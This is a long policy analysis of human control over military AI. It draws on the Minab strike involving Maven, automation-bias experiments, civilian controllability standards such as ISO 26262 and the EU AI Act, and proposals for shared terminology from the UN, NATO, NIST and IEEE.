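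Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, June 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*).

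The Pentagon has not released its findings or an account of what Maven contributed. More than 120 House Democrats asked about Maven's role in March, and lawmakers demanded the findings again in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. O'Connor found that it was still unpublished on 26 November.

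### What "a human makes the final decision" leaves open

Amodei's statement may well be true of Minab. David Petraeus, the retired general, believes that a person made the final decision there, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). He is well informed, but the unpublished inquiry may contradict him. Even if he is right, a human decision was not enough to prevent the strike from killing more than 150 people.

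To judge the quality of the decision, an assessor would need to know what the officer saw. One officer might see a recommendation, a set of coordinates and the label "Revolutionary Guard facility". Another might also see that the label was many years old and that a recent image showed a playground at the site. Both officers would make the final decision, but the first would have little chance of making a good one.

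The assessor would also need to know how long the officer had. Checking 1,000 targets for half an hour each would take one person 500 hours, or about 42 twelve-hour shifts. A large headquarters could manage that if planners prepared many of the targets before the war, as they presumably did, but a one-person civilian-harm group could not. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that "meaningful human control" over the choice of targets is harder to ensure because operators have little time to review the intelligence.

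However, more time would have helped only if the officer had used it to check other sources. The record had already been wrong for years, and studying it for longer would not have revealed the error. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

This resembles the Patriot case in that both groups acted on a label presented by software, and the information that would have corrected it existed where they couldn't see it. The officers planning the first day's strikes had less of an excuse, because they were not under attack and had more time than the Patriot crew, who had a minute and believed they were in danger.

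### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is psychologists' term for over-reliance on a machine's advice. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested it using a simulated drone task in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw a rapid series of aerial images, each marked as showing either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember whether it showed enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, and they could change it before choosing whether to fire. The robot's opinions were random, and the researchers had warned participants that it could be wrong. Yet when it disagreed, participants reversed their answers in roughly 60% of cases or more, and their accuracy fell substantially.

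A calculation shows how much harm such advice can do. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and gives way in 60% of disagreements, whether right or wrong. In 100 disagreements, the person starts with 70 correct answers and keeps 28 of them, then corrects 18 of the 30 wrong ones. The total is 46 correct answers, fewer than the 50 expected from tossing a coin.

The participants were students and online volunteers, and the task relied on a fleeting memory, so trained officers with a file in front of them might resist bad advice better. But the officers at Central Command had more reason to trust Maven than the participants had to trust a robot that gave random answers.

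Another experiment came closer to the Patriot crew's task. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. They report in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were again members of the public, but the result gives reason to doubt that a two-day course would fix automation bias. It also suggests that testers should try a system on crews with different amounts of training, because overreliance may not rise or fall steadily with training.

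The two experiments make it unsafe to assume that a person who can reject recommendations will reject the bad ones, though neither shows what happened at Minab. When testers plant mistakes in targeting software, they could use outdated records.

### Whether human control covers decision-support systems

Maven is a decision-support system because it recommends targets and a person decides. Most definitions in the debate over autonomous weapons therefore exclude it. The Tomahawk missiles that Torpey says hit the school don't change that classification, since a person had presumably assigned them that target.

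| Standard | Does it cover software that recommends a target to a person? |
|---|---|
| American directive on autonomy in weapon systems | Apparently not; it covers weapons |
| UN experts' description (2026) | No, because a person intervenes before the weapon engages |
| ICRC definition | No, for the same reason |
| British rules in JSP 936 | Yes |
| NATO exploratory team's working description | Yes, because it covers any AI-based system |

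One argument for leaving such software out is that a person remains responsible and the ordinary law of war still applies. Minab partly supports this, because the UN mission applied the duty to verify a target without needing to define AI or human control. Requiring special assurance for every program that informs a decision to use force would also be too broad, because it would cover digital maps, weather forecasts and general-purpose chatbots. Torpey describes a special operations analyst whose chatbot wrongly claimed that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran.

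But the law judges an attack after it has happened, and assurance is supposed to find weaknesses before then. The American directive's trials and senior reviews apply to a drone that picks its own targets but apparently not to software that proposes a thousand targets to hurried staff, though other rules may cover that software. That division does not match where civilians are most at risk. A narrower rule could cover software that nominates or ranks targets and leave out maps and weather forecasts. The analyst's chatbot would be a borderline case, because it nominated a target only when somebody used it to do so.

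A buyer could then write requirements for the human role. The software might have to show the date of the newest image behind each recommendation, search connected databases for contrary notes, and warn the user when a public map labels a site as a school or hospital. Testers could check each requirement. Larry Lewis, who briefed the Defense Science Board's Patriot inquiry and later advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features to prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them". Palantir's additions after the strike suggest that at least some such features were technically feasible.

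Requirements like these might have exposed the mismatch between what some users expected of Maven and what Palantir thought it had agreed to provide. Those users thought that somebody or something was checking for stale records. This mismatch is the closest thing to a failure of shared understanding in what has been reported about Minab. But it concerned what the product did, and the officers could have had the same misunderstanding even if they had agreed on the meaning of "human control".

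### Why two incidents can't settle the role of terminology

No public evidence shows that anyone at the Patriot battery or Central Command acted on a disputed definition. An agreed definition of human control also wouldn't have removed several causes of the two failures. The Tornado's IFF would still have lost power, and the analyst's note would still have sat in a separate system. A definition could have helped only indirectly, by leading someone to write and test a requirement that exposed the problem. That is plausible in both cases but can't be confirmed.

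The incidents are also a biased sample, because people investigate disasters but rarely record the occasions when an officer rejected a recommendation. Such mistakes can happen without modern AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and O'Connor notes that investigators blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel. Lewis warns that civilian casualties often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up this kind of error.

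Comparing officers' decisions with their outcomes across many strikes would be better evidence than either incident. Central Command could measure how many of Maven's recommendations its officers rejected across some 13,000 strikes, how long they spent on each, and how many of the approved targets later proved to be mistakes. The number of mistakes matters most because a low rejection rate is ambiguous without it. Lewis makes a similar point about the whole campaign, arguing that nobody can tell whether AI tools are making things better or worse unless somebody assesses the effects of the operations that involve them.

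## Civilian standards: where control has been given a testable meaning

Engineers outside defence have also had to divide work between people and machines, and some have quantified that division. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and set out one of the earliest scales, which is still in use. It has ten levels at which a person and a computer can share a decision.

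| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, until the person hands over a decision to carry out | Does everything up to that point |
| 2 | Works out the options | Chooses one |
| 3 | Works out the options and suggests one | Chooses, and may ignore the suggestion |
| 4 | Selects an action | Decides whether to do it |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Approves or refuses |
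| 6 | Selects an action and announces it in plenty of time | May stop it |
| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports afterwards | Hears what happened |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports if asked | May ask |
| 9 | Does the whole job and decides whether to report | May hear what happened |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report | May never know |

Most people would say a human is in the loop at every level from 1 to 5, so the scale distinguishes cases that the phrase "in the loop" covers together. Maven, which recommends targets to an officer, would be at about level 3. A ship's missile defence would be at level 5 if it waits for approval and at level 6 if it fires unless the operator cancels.

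Level 6 depends on the phrase "in plenty of time", which is undefined. A popular version that Sheridan published with two colleagues in 2000 gives the person "a restricted time to veto" instead. Two engineers could therefore both report level 6, one meaning that the person has plenty of time to veto and the other that the time is restricted.

The usual scale for automation in cars comes from SAE International, an engineers' association, which first published it in 2014. At level 0 the driver does all the driving. At level 1 the car controls either steering or speed, and at level 2 it controls both, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. At level 3 the car does all the driving in certain conditions, such as on a motorway in dry weather, and the driver may look away but must take over on request. A level 4 car can bring itself to safety if nobody takes over. A level 5 car can do so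 anywhere a person could drive.

This let manufacturers agree on which guidance applies to which car. *Human–Vehicle Integration in the Code of Practice for Automated Driving* (Wolter, Caccia Dominioni and colleagues, 2020) explains that an older industry code worked for levels 1 and 2 but not for level 3, where drivers may be busy with something else when the car signals them to take over. Engineers from Ford, Toyota, BMW, Jaguar Land Rover and Fiat's research centre worked on a new code. Its 39 main questions about drivers include how other activities affect the time they need to take over.

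A level 3 label only establishes that the driver must take over on request. It doesn't show that drivers can.

### Why the Defense Science Board rejected levels

The exploratory team behind NATO's six dimensions considered such levels too simple to describe human control. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado would be at about level 5 on the 1978 scale, if the software proposed the engagement and the crew launched the missile. A crew with the right identification codes, a working link to headquarters and training in recognising false alarms would be at the same level, because the scale covers who did which part of the job but not what the crew knew.

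The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) went further and advised the Pentagon to stop using levels altogether. The board wanted the armed forces to make more use of autonomy, but it objected to levels because the services, and even groups within one service, had spent a lot of time and money on competing definitions.

The board's main objection was that levels draw attention to the computer and away from how people and the computer work together. Levels also suggest that a system stays at one level for a whole mission. But a drone might fly between waypoints by itself and propose a new route for its operator to approve, while the operator alone controls its weapon, so no single level describes the drone even at one moment. According to the board, planners had misread Sheridan's work by treating his vocabulary for describing who is doing what at a given time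 as a series of levels for developers to work up through.

The board proposed examining each design from three angles instead. The first is rank, meaning which tasks the vehicle's operator, the team leader and the mission commander each share with a computer. The second is time, because the division of work changes between take-off, the mission and landing. The third is a set of trade-offs, such as between performing best in expected conditions and coping with surprises, or between collecting more data and making sense of it. The Predator drone, for example, collected so much data that the forces needed 30% more analysts, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot.

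This is better guidance for designers, but testers can't use it to pass or fail a system. Each project also still needs definitions, because somebody has to write down how people and the machine divide each task.

Four months later, the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems sorted weapons into categories anyway. That was reasonable, because categories work well for deciding which rules apply, as they did for the carmakers, but a weapon's category is poor evidence that a person can affect the outcome.

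### Controllability in ISO 26262

ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard that the NATO workshop in Berlin pointed to, defines *controllability* as the ability of the people involved to avoid a specified harm by reacting in time. Suppose a fault makes a car's lane-centring system steer towards oncoming traffic. If nearly every driver can steer back, controllability is high. Even this definition varies between sources. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) gives a version that mentions only the driver, although the controllability classes also count other road users, such as a cyclist who can swerve.

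| Class | Description | Share of people who can avoid the harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | No percentage |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more |
| C2 | Normally controllable | At least 90% but less than 99% |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% |

Engineers also rate severity, from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). They rate exposure, the likelihood of being in a situation where the fault would matter, from E1 (very low) to E4 (high). A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, which determines how rigorously engineers must design and check the system. Adding the three class numbers gives the same level. A total of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. For lower totals, ordinary quality management is enough.

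NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, has applied this part of the standard to a generic lane-centring system. In my own simplified example of the kind of fault described above, the car could kill someone (S3), and drivers spend much of their time on roads where the fault matters (E4). If fewer than 90% of drivers can correct the steering (C3), the ratings add up to 10 (3 + 4 + 3), which is level D. If 95% can (C2), they add up to 9, which is level C, and the target for random hardware failures loosens from one per 100 million hours to one per 10 million.

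The percentage therefore affects how much a manufacturer must spend on the machine, so a team that wants a cheaper design has an incentive to rate drivers' ability highly. Engineers also find the ratings difficult to assign. *Agonising Over ASILS* (Ellims and Monkhouse, 2018) describes problems encountered while developing an in-wheel electric motor and questions the emphasis on the final letter.

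### What twenty successful drivers prove

A 2009 industry code of practice offers a test for C2 in which at least twenty drivers experience the fault without expecting it, and all of them must avoid harm. Wolter and colleagues cite the number of participants who must pass such a test as an example of an accepted pass-or-fail criterion.

Twenty successes in twenty trials do not prove a success rate of 90%. If the true rate were 90%, this result would occur with probability 0.9^20, or about 0.12, so a car just short of C2 would pass the twenty-trial test about one time in eight. At a true rate of 85%, the probability drops to 0.85^20, or about 0.04. The result therefore supports a claim of at least 85% with 95% confidence, which is sufficient for C2 under the code. To support 90% with the same confidence, a team needs 29 successes out of 29. To support the 99% required for C1, it needs 299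 out of 299.

| True share of drivers who can avoid harm | Chance that 20 out of 20 succeed | Chance that 29 out of 29 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 85% | 4% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% | 5% |
| 95% | 36% | 23% |
| 99% | 82% | 75% |

Good designs also often fail the test. A car that 95% of drivers can control belongs in C2, yet it fails the twenty-driver test almost two times in three. A manufacturer might be tempted to repeat the test. If the true rate is 90% and the car is unchanged, five attempts give a 48% chance of at least one perfect score, so anyone relying on the certificate needs to know how many attempts came before it.

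Under the code, 299 drivers were too many to test, so engineers commonly leave the choice between C1 and C2 to experts. In *ISO 26262 Controllability Evaluation Technique by Expert Riders* (2015), Kawakoshi, Kobayashi and Hasegawa had expert motorcyclists rate faults on real vehicles. The riders gave similar ratings, and all of them rated unintended deceleration in a turn as C0. This suggests that the method is consistent, but an expert may easily correct a wobble that would throw a beginner.

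The arithmetic also holds only if the participants represent the people who will use the system. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) compared how drivers perceived partly automated driving with how they behaved in a simulator. Its 24 participants would be enough for the C2 test, but all were aged 23 to 36 and came from the student and research community at Delft University of Technology, so they would provide little evidence about a 70-year-old driver. The paper presents its results as preliminary.

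ISO 26262 assumes a driver in good condition. The code for automated driving from EUCAR (2022), the European carmakers' research council, also includes questions about whether elderly, ill or motion-sick drivers can cope with a failure, and whether drivers lose skill or begin to misuse the system after they buy it. It gives no percentages for these, so a team could answer "yes" to every question on much weaker evidence than a test with twenty drivers.

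### Systems that work as designed, and cars without drivers

ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions, so a high level under it does not protect against a bad specification. A companion standard, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), covers hazards caused by a system's inadequate specification or performance. The Patriot software that mistook the Tornado for a missile was applying the criteria its designers had given it. A military version of ISO 26262 would not have covered that part of the accident, so ISO 21448 would be a closer model.

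The original idea of controllability also fails when a car has no driver. Shinde and colleagues propose two additions for SAE levels 4 and 5. *Transferability* is the vehicle's ability to switch from its main software to a backup that brings it to safety in time. *Predictability* is how well other road users can anticipate the vehicle's behaviour before they have to commit to their own.

Shinde and colleagues grade transferability from T0, the best, to T3, and compare the class claimed for a vehicle with the class the evidence supports. For example, engineers may design a truck to pull onto the hard shoulder when its software fails, and rate it T1. On a road where snow blocks the shoulder, the truck may only be able to stop in its lane, which is T2. The company must then qualify its claim, test further or keep the truck off such roads. Shinde and colleagues reject any class reported without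 the operating conditions, the definition of failure, the sample size and the lower confidence bound. Allies who exchange certificates could usefully adopt that rule.

Their proposal also shows that a measure of human control can give a high score when no human is involved. Someone who applied it to weapons could report excellent controllability for a munition that reliably disables itself when it loses its radio link. That is a valuable safety feature, but it does not show that a person can stop an attack.

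Predictability, as civilian standards use it, would be harder to apply to military systems. Villagers near an armed robot would be safer if they could tell what it was about to do, but the same predictability would also protect the enemy fighters among them.

### General AI standards and the EU AI Act

Standards that apply to all kinds of AI use "controllability" in another sense. ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification from 2024, calls a system controllable if a human or another external agent can intervene in its functioning. The specification covers how a controller observes the system's state, how control passes back and forth, and how to verify both.

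A missile defence system might have a working cancel button but give its operator only two seconds to press it. The system is controllable under TS 8200 because someone can intervene, but it would probably be C3 by the percentages in ISO 26262 because most operators would be too late. A contractor could truthfully write "controllability verified" under either standard. The "external agent" in TS 8200 may also be another program, so a buyer who cares about human control has to ask whether a person or a program can intervene.

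ISO and IEC have also been drafting ISO/IEC 42105, guidance on human oversight of AI systems, which was unfinished in 2025. Guidance can help an organisation decide whom to train and what to record, but it can't serve as a pass/fail test because a company can depart from it without failing to meet a requirement.

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, is law. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. The people in charge must be able to:

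- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system
- stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

This list is more specific than the American or British adjectives for military systems, and a team could design a trial for each item. But the Act sets no threshold for these abilities and requires them only "as appropriate and proportionate".

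One rule in Article 14 sets a number that is easy to check. If a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities. But even this rule doesn't measure how well those people check the match, and two officers who look at the same blurred image may well make the same mistake.

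The Act originally applied these duties from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was that the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, had missed their first deadline for the supporting standards, in April 2025. Their draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-1, also covers logging and transparency. Once the Commission formally recognises a finished standard, a company that follows it can presume it meets the corresponding part of the law. Without one, each company must work out for itself what "effectively" requires.

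None of this binds armed forces directly, because the Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### What defence can borrow

The most useful thing about ISO 26262 is probably that it fixed the percentages before anyone tested a particular car, so a manufacturer can't decide that its results are appropriate after seeing them. A driver's ability to recover lowers the demands on the machine only if somebody can justify the rating. Engineers who lack evidence can choose C3, which demands the most of the machine. The American and British military rules could use the same approach to stop an untested operator from lowering a system's risk rating.

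Defence already has a standard it could build on. NHTSA compared ISO 26262 with five other standards, including MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's system safety standard. That standard sorts software by how much control it has over dangerous hardware. In the top category, "autonomous", the software could cause an accident before anyone or anything could safely intervene. In the next, "semi-autonomous", there is time to intervene. The category and the severity of the possible accident together determine how thoroughly engineers must check the software.

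The Pentagon's directive on weapons and MIL-STD-882E define "semi-autonomous" and "autonomous" differently. Under the directive, a homing missile is semi-autonomous if a person chose its target, but MIL-STD-882E might class its guidance software as autonomous if nobody can call the missile back. A shared glossary would help avoid such conflicts.

The Pentagon's safety standard has no equivalent of the 90% and 99% thresholds, but a navy could add them. In the earlier example of a jointly bought ship defence system, crews cancelled 47 of 50 mistaken engagements. If those were 50 independent trials, the result supports a claim, with 95% confidence, that crews would cancel at least 85% of mistaken engagements. Twenty successes in 20 trials would support almost the same claim, and under the carmakers' practice that would be enough for C2. The navy might want a stricter threshold for shooting at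 airliners, but it would know what level of performance it was rejecting.

Defence could also copy the use of unsuspecting participants, because crews who know that a trial includes false alarms will look for them. But each person can be surprised only once, so a small force would soon run out of people to test.

### What is harder to sample

The method works for cars because engineers can sample drivers and roads, introduce faults deliberately, and define success as the driver avoiding the crash. Enemy behavior is harder to sample because, unlike snow on a road, it changes in response to a system's weaknesses. An enemy who learns that operators struggle with two simultaneous missiles will fire two, so an exposure rating based on past attacks could be wrong within a week.

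Rules of engagement cause a similar problem. The correct response to an unidentified aircraft may change overnight if a commander allows crews to fire only in self-defence, whereas a driver should avoid oncoming traffic on every trip. Testers can repeat the trials under several sets of rules, but each set needs its own participants, and commanders may write new rules during the war.

Lawful judgement is the hardest to score. Testers know which aircraft in a simulator are friendly and which targets are schools. But an attack on a military target may still be unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and experienced lawyers can disagree about that. A panel of lawyers could mark the answers, but the trials would then measure how often officers agree with the panel. That figure would be useful as long as it isn't reported as the percentage of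 lawful decisions.

These objections apply less to a ship's defence against missiles over open water, which resembles the automotive case fairly closely, than to choosing targets in a city. Because city targeting lacks that resemblance, a percentage borrowed from cars would give false precision there.

### Products with civilian and military buyers

Many products have both civilian and military buyers, so an army may receive evidence produced under civilian standards even if it didn't ask for any. ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, applies to electrical and electronic systems in series-production road vehicles. A truck sold to both hauliers and an army would therefore normally come with ISO 26262 ratings.

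Those ratings assume civilian use. Suppose a fault in the truck's stability control matters only on steep unpaved tracks, where it could kill (S3) and few drivers could recover (C3). Hauliers hardly ever use such tracks (E1), so the total is 3 + 1 + 3 = 7, or level A. An army that drives on them every day would rate exposure E4, which raises the total to 10, or level D. The truck and its software are identical, but the civilian certificate no longer supports the claim the army needs. The army could see this if it received the individual ratings, but not if it received only the letter.

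If a company sells the same face-recognition software to border police and to an army, the AI Act's military exclusion doesn't cover the product as a whole, because its purpose isn't exclusively military. The company has to meet the Act's requirements for the civilian market, and the army can still use the software for defence. The army could ask for the evidence on human oversight as part of the contract, which would cost the company little.

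But that evidence might show how well border officers check a match when a traveller stands in front of them with a passport. A soldier who checks a face in drone footage has a worse image and no passport, and can't ask the person a question. The army could reuse the test procedure, the training material and perhaps the stop function, but it would need new trials to measure how often its own soldiers reject a false match. If the company sells a separate version only to armed forces, the Act doesn't require even the civilian evidence, and the buyer gets only the evidence its contract requires.

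## Proposals for a common vocabulary, and the objections

An army that buys the same software as a border force can define human oversight in its own contract. But the next army to buy it has to start again, and so does any ally that wants to rely on the first army's tests. Several groups have therefore proposed vocabularies that many buyers could share. The proposals differ most in who would own the terms and have to settle disputes about their meaning.

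| Proposal | Who would own the terms | How they would fix them | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A taxonomy of human oversight and related concepts | States, through the United Nations | Negotiation, with technical experts taking part | One phrase covers very different uses of AI |
| Civilian terms for the Pentagon | NIST, the US standards institute | NIST's own drafting process | The Pentagon and its suppliers misunderstand each other |
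| An official NATO term | The NATO allies | Consensus | Allies use different words in joint work |
| A formal ontology | Standards bodies such as the IEEE | Expert working groups | Ordinary language is ambiguous |
| "Meaningful human command" | Armed forces | Existing military doctrine | Machines have to act while out of contact |
| Parallel glossaries | Each country owns its own | Each country writes its own entries | Readers mistake a partner's meaning |

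### The webinar of May 2026

On 7 May 2026, more than 160 people from diplomacy, engineering, universities and civil society joined the UN disarmament office's webinar on vocabulary. According to Richard, speakers found that communities attach different meanings to "trust", "reliability", "accuracy", "predictability", "autonomy", "human-machine teaming", "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgment".

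Confusing accuracy with predictability could be particularly harmful. In AI research, accuracy is the share of correct answers a model gives on a test set. In the talks on autonomous weapons, predictability means that people can anticipate how a weapon will function across all the circumstances in which they expect to use it. Suppose a model labels 98% of its test images correctly, but none of the test images shows fog. The model is accurate, but a commander can't predict what it will do in fog. The panellists feared that officials who read too much into an accuracy figure would trust the system too much and leave people less time to decide.

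Reliability, a measurable property of a system under stated conditions, also differs from trust, which is what people believe about the system. One panellist described "trust by proxy", in which junior leaders trust a system because their superiors appear to. A survey showing that a crew trusts its equipment therefore cannot replace a test of the equipment.

The panellists called for a taxonomy, endorsed by technical experts, that would divide concepts such as human oversight by function, domain and scale. It could distinguish software that ranks targets from software that intercepts missiles, the open sea from a city, and one ship from a campaign that strikes a thousand targets a day. A rule that one officer must examine every target might suit the ship but not the campaign. The taxonomy would be far more useful to a test team than a single definition, but it would grow quickly, since ten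 functions, five domains and four scales make 200 combinations. States would probably have to start with the few combinations that worry them most, such as choosing targets in cities.

The panel disagreed about whether the systems themselves cause civilian harm. Some speakers attributed civilian casualty rates in current operations to these misunderstandings. Another blamed "the outsourcing of human control" and argued that certain armed forces had used large armed drones to reduce civilian casualties to an unprecedented degree over two decades. Clearer terms could save lives if the first group is right, because an officer who knew what "accurate" meant would check more targets, but the other speaker's view implies that officers mainly need the time, staff and orders to check them.

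The drone comparison is weak evidence about AI, because human crews generally flew those aircraft by remote control and chose what to attack. It does support the narrower point that results depend on how people use a system. Both explanations may apply to the strike on the school at Minab, where hurried staff reportedly expected too much of the Maven software.

### What the Geneva exchanges did with it

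The webinar was partly preparation for informal talks in Geneva from 15 to 17 June. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes these as the first such gathering under UN auspices. The agenda, UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), set aside one hour for terminology. The questions for that hour were what "military domain" and "responsibility" mean, how AI safety differs from AI security, and what practical steps would help people agree on terms. Human control was not among the concepts listed for that hour, but it came up in the questions for the next day's session on deployment and use.

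The exchanges don't appear to have produced a taxonomy or any agreed definition. Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta (2026), in *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*, report that the discussion began with what "AI in the military domain" means and ended with "more questions" open than settled. The list of phrases also kept growing. NDTV reported that India wanted states to preserve human judgement and oversight "throughout the AI lifecycle". That scope is closer to Britain's policy than to the text on autonomous weapons that the experts' group adopted in September.

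The United States did not attend. A UN taxonomy written without it might help many countries, but it would not give the other NATO allies a term they share with their largest partner. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* reports that most states wanted a new UN process, and that several wanted any working group to focus on specific subjects, such as how to design responsible systems. Such a group would be a better place to work on definitions than a general debate, because delegates would have a particular use in mind.

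Discussing terminology could displace other work. SIPRI observes that many international conversations about AI and security have remained exploratory, with participants trying to agree on terms and identify concerns rather than devise concrete ways to address them. One speaker at the May webinar wanted to connect existing forums so that participants would not have to explain the same terms again in each new one.

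### Borrowing civilian terms

CSET proposes a quicker route for the United States. The defence department would mostly stop maintaining its own vocabulary for responsible AI and use the terms in the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, a civilian agency. It would adopt six of NIST's terms: accuracy, robustness, transparency, explainability, interpretability and privacy-enhanced. It would also reword three of its own ethical principles to match NIST's, changing "reliable" to "reliability", "equitable" to "managing bias" and "governable" to "safe". Only "responsible" and "traceable" would keep special military definitions, because CSET considers them unique to the department's mission.

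This would let engineers at a company that sells similar software to a hospital and an air force use one set of definitions for both. The department would also not have to negotiate terms that others have already worked out.

The change from "governable" to "safe" is the most awkward for human control. In the Pentagon's ethical principles, a governable system is one that people can disengage or deactivate if it behaves in unintended ways. NIST's framework describes a safe system as one that does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. A weapon that works properly endangers life on purpose, so the department would have to adapt the definition heavily and make sure it still covered the ability to switch a system off. None of the eleven terms is "human judgment" or "human control", so the proposal would leave the central phrase of the American directive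 undefined.

In January 2024 the UK Civil Aviation Authority published *Speaking a common language*, a terminology framework for AI in aviation. A regulator is well placed to get its terms adopted, because companies that need its approval have a reason to use them in their evidence. Military coalitions have no equivalent regulator. NATO does not license weapons for its members, so a manufacturer could ignore a NATO glossary and still sell to any ally that did not object.

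### How NATO agrees a term

NATO has a procedure for official terms. A committee or a member country proposes a term and a definition. The NATO Terminology Office checks the draft against its drafting rules and existing entries, specialists in the field revise it, and the member countries approve it by consensus. The entry then goes into the public database NATOTerm, in English and French, with the label "NATO Agreed". Drafters should leave a word undefined if an ordinary dictionary already gives the meaning that NATO needs.

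NATO does not appear to have published an agreed term for human control of AI-enabled systems. The working description from its exploratory team is a research tool, not an agreed term. The nearest official language is in the alliance's 2021 AI strategy, which lists "governability" among its principles and calls for "appropriate human-machine interaction". The strategy does not define "appropriate", which other documents also use without defining.

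NATO's agreed definition of "control" by itself is the authority a commander exercises over part of the activities of subordinate units, including responsibility for carrying out orders. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes almost the same definition from Australian doctrine. A staff officer who learned the word this way could take "human control of the drones" to mean which headquarters the drone unit reports to, whereas an engineer would look for a way to stop the drones.

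Translating "control" into French could also reveal that English speakers disagree about what it means. *Contrôle* often means checking, as in a ticket inspection, while *maîtrise* is closer to mastery, so drafters of a bilingual entry would have to decide which they meant.

An agreed NATO term would be useful because allies could cite it in joint requirements without first negotiating a definition. Russia and China have no veto in NATO, and the allies already share a good deal of doctrine. But Britain and Norway, which disagreed in Geneva about where to put the word "human", would both have to approve the term. They might agree on something narrower than human control, such as when a measurement of decision time starts and stops. Britain could then keep its national policy and still use the NATO term in test reports.

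### Definitions a computer can check

Prestes et al. recommend a formal ontology because they don't think better prose will solve the problem. In computing, an ontology is a description of a field's concepts and the relations between them, written precisely enough for a computer to process. It also contains rules, called axioms, that limit how anyone may interpret the concepts.

Their main example comes from IEEE 7007, a standard for ethically driven robots published in 2021 by the IEEE, an engineers' association. In this standard, an *agent* applies a *plan*, which consists of one or more *actions* and must satisfy *norms*. Robots and people are both kinds of agent. A *social collection*, such as a government or a company, influences which norms apply. Brazil has suggested that the Geneva experts on autonomous weapons use the standard as a basis for confidence-building measures.

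Prestes and the other two researchers then sketch an ontology for military tasks, in which at least one agent performs each task and one or more agents can be responsible for the outcome. They suggest that these agents could be the agents defined in IEEE 7007. But a robot is an agent in IEEE 7007, so the combined description does not require the responsible agent to be a person. A reader of an ordinary policy document would probably assume that a person was responsible. Writing the relations down makes the gap easy to see, and one more axiom can close it.

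For the missile defence system that three invented allies judged differently, a small ontology might include these rules:

| Rule | What a computer could check |
|---|---|
| Every engagement has at least one responsible agent who is a person | Whether the record names that person |
| Every engagement has a decision time in seconds | Whether anyone has entered a number |
| Either an operator can cancel the engagement, or it takes place inside a zone that a commander approved | Which kind of control the crew used |

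Under the second rule, the software would reject any record that left "sufficient time" blank, so the test team would not receive it. The third would let countries with different ideas of control share one database. A country concerned with operators could select the engagements that an operator was able to cancel, while one concerned with planning could select those inside approved zones.

However, the software can only confirm that the record names an operator. It can't detect whether the operator was paying attention or determine what the number of seconds should be. Ontologies also take time to write. The IEEE began its work on robotics in 2010 and published the first standard in 2015, and Prestes et al. acknowledge that the existing standards contain fairly general terms, so experts would have to develop the military ones. Few diplomats could negotiate over such a document, so it would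 probably work best as a technical annex to wording that governments had already agreed on.

### From human control to human command

Other researchers want to replace the word "control". *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) addresses machines that act too fast for people to follow, or so slowly that people lose concentration. It proposes a solution based on the advance care directive, which patients can sign to set out the treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. A commander would sign an "advance control directive" authorising a system to take certain actions in future conditions. Before signing, the commander would work with the system in exercises and simulations. These exercises and simulations could slow down a cyber defence that reacts in milliseconds, or speed up an underwater vehicle on a long patrol, until a person could follow what it was doing.

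Writing the directive is a form of the prior control that a Harpy user exercises before launch, but it would leave a document for an assessor to examine. That document could show which situations the commander considered and which ones nobody thought of.

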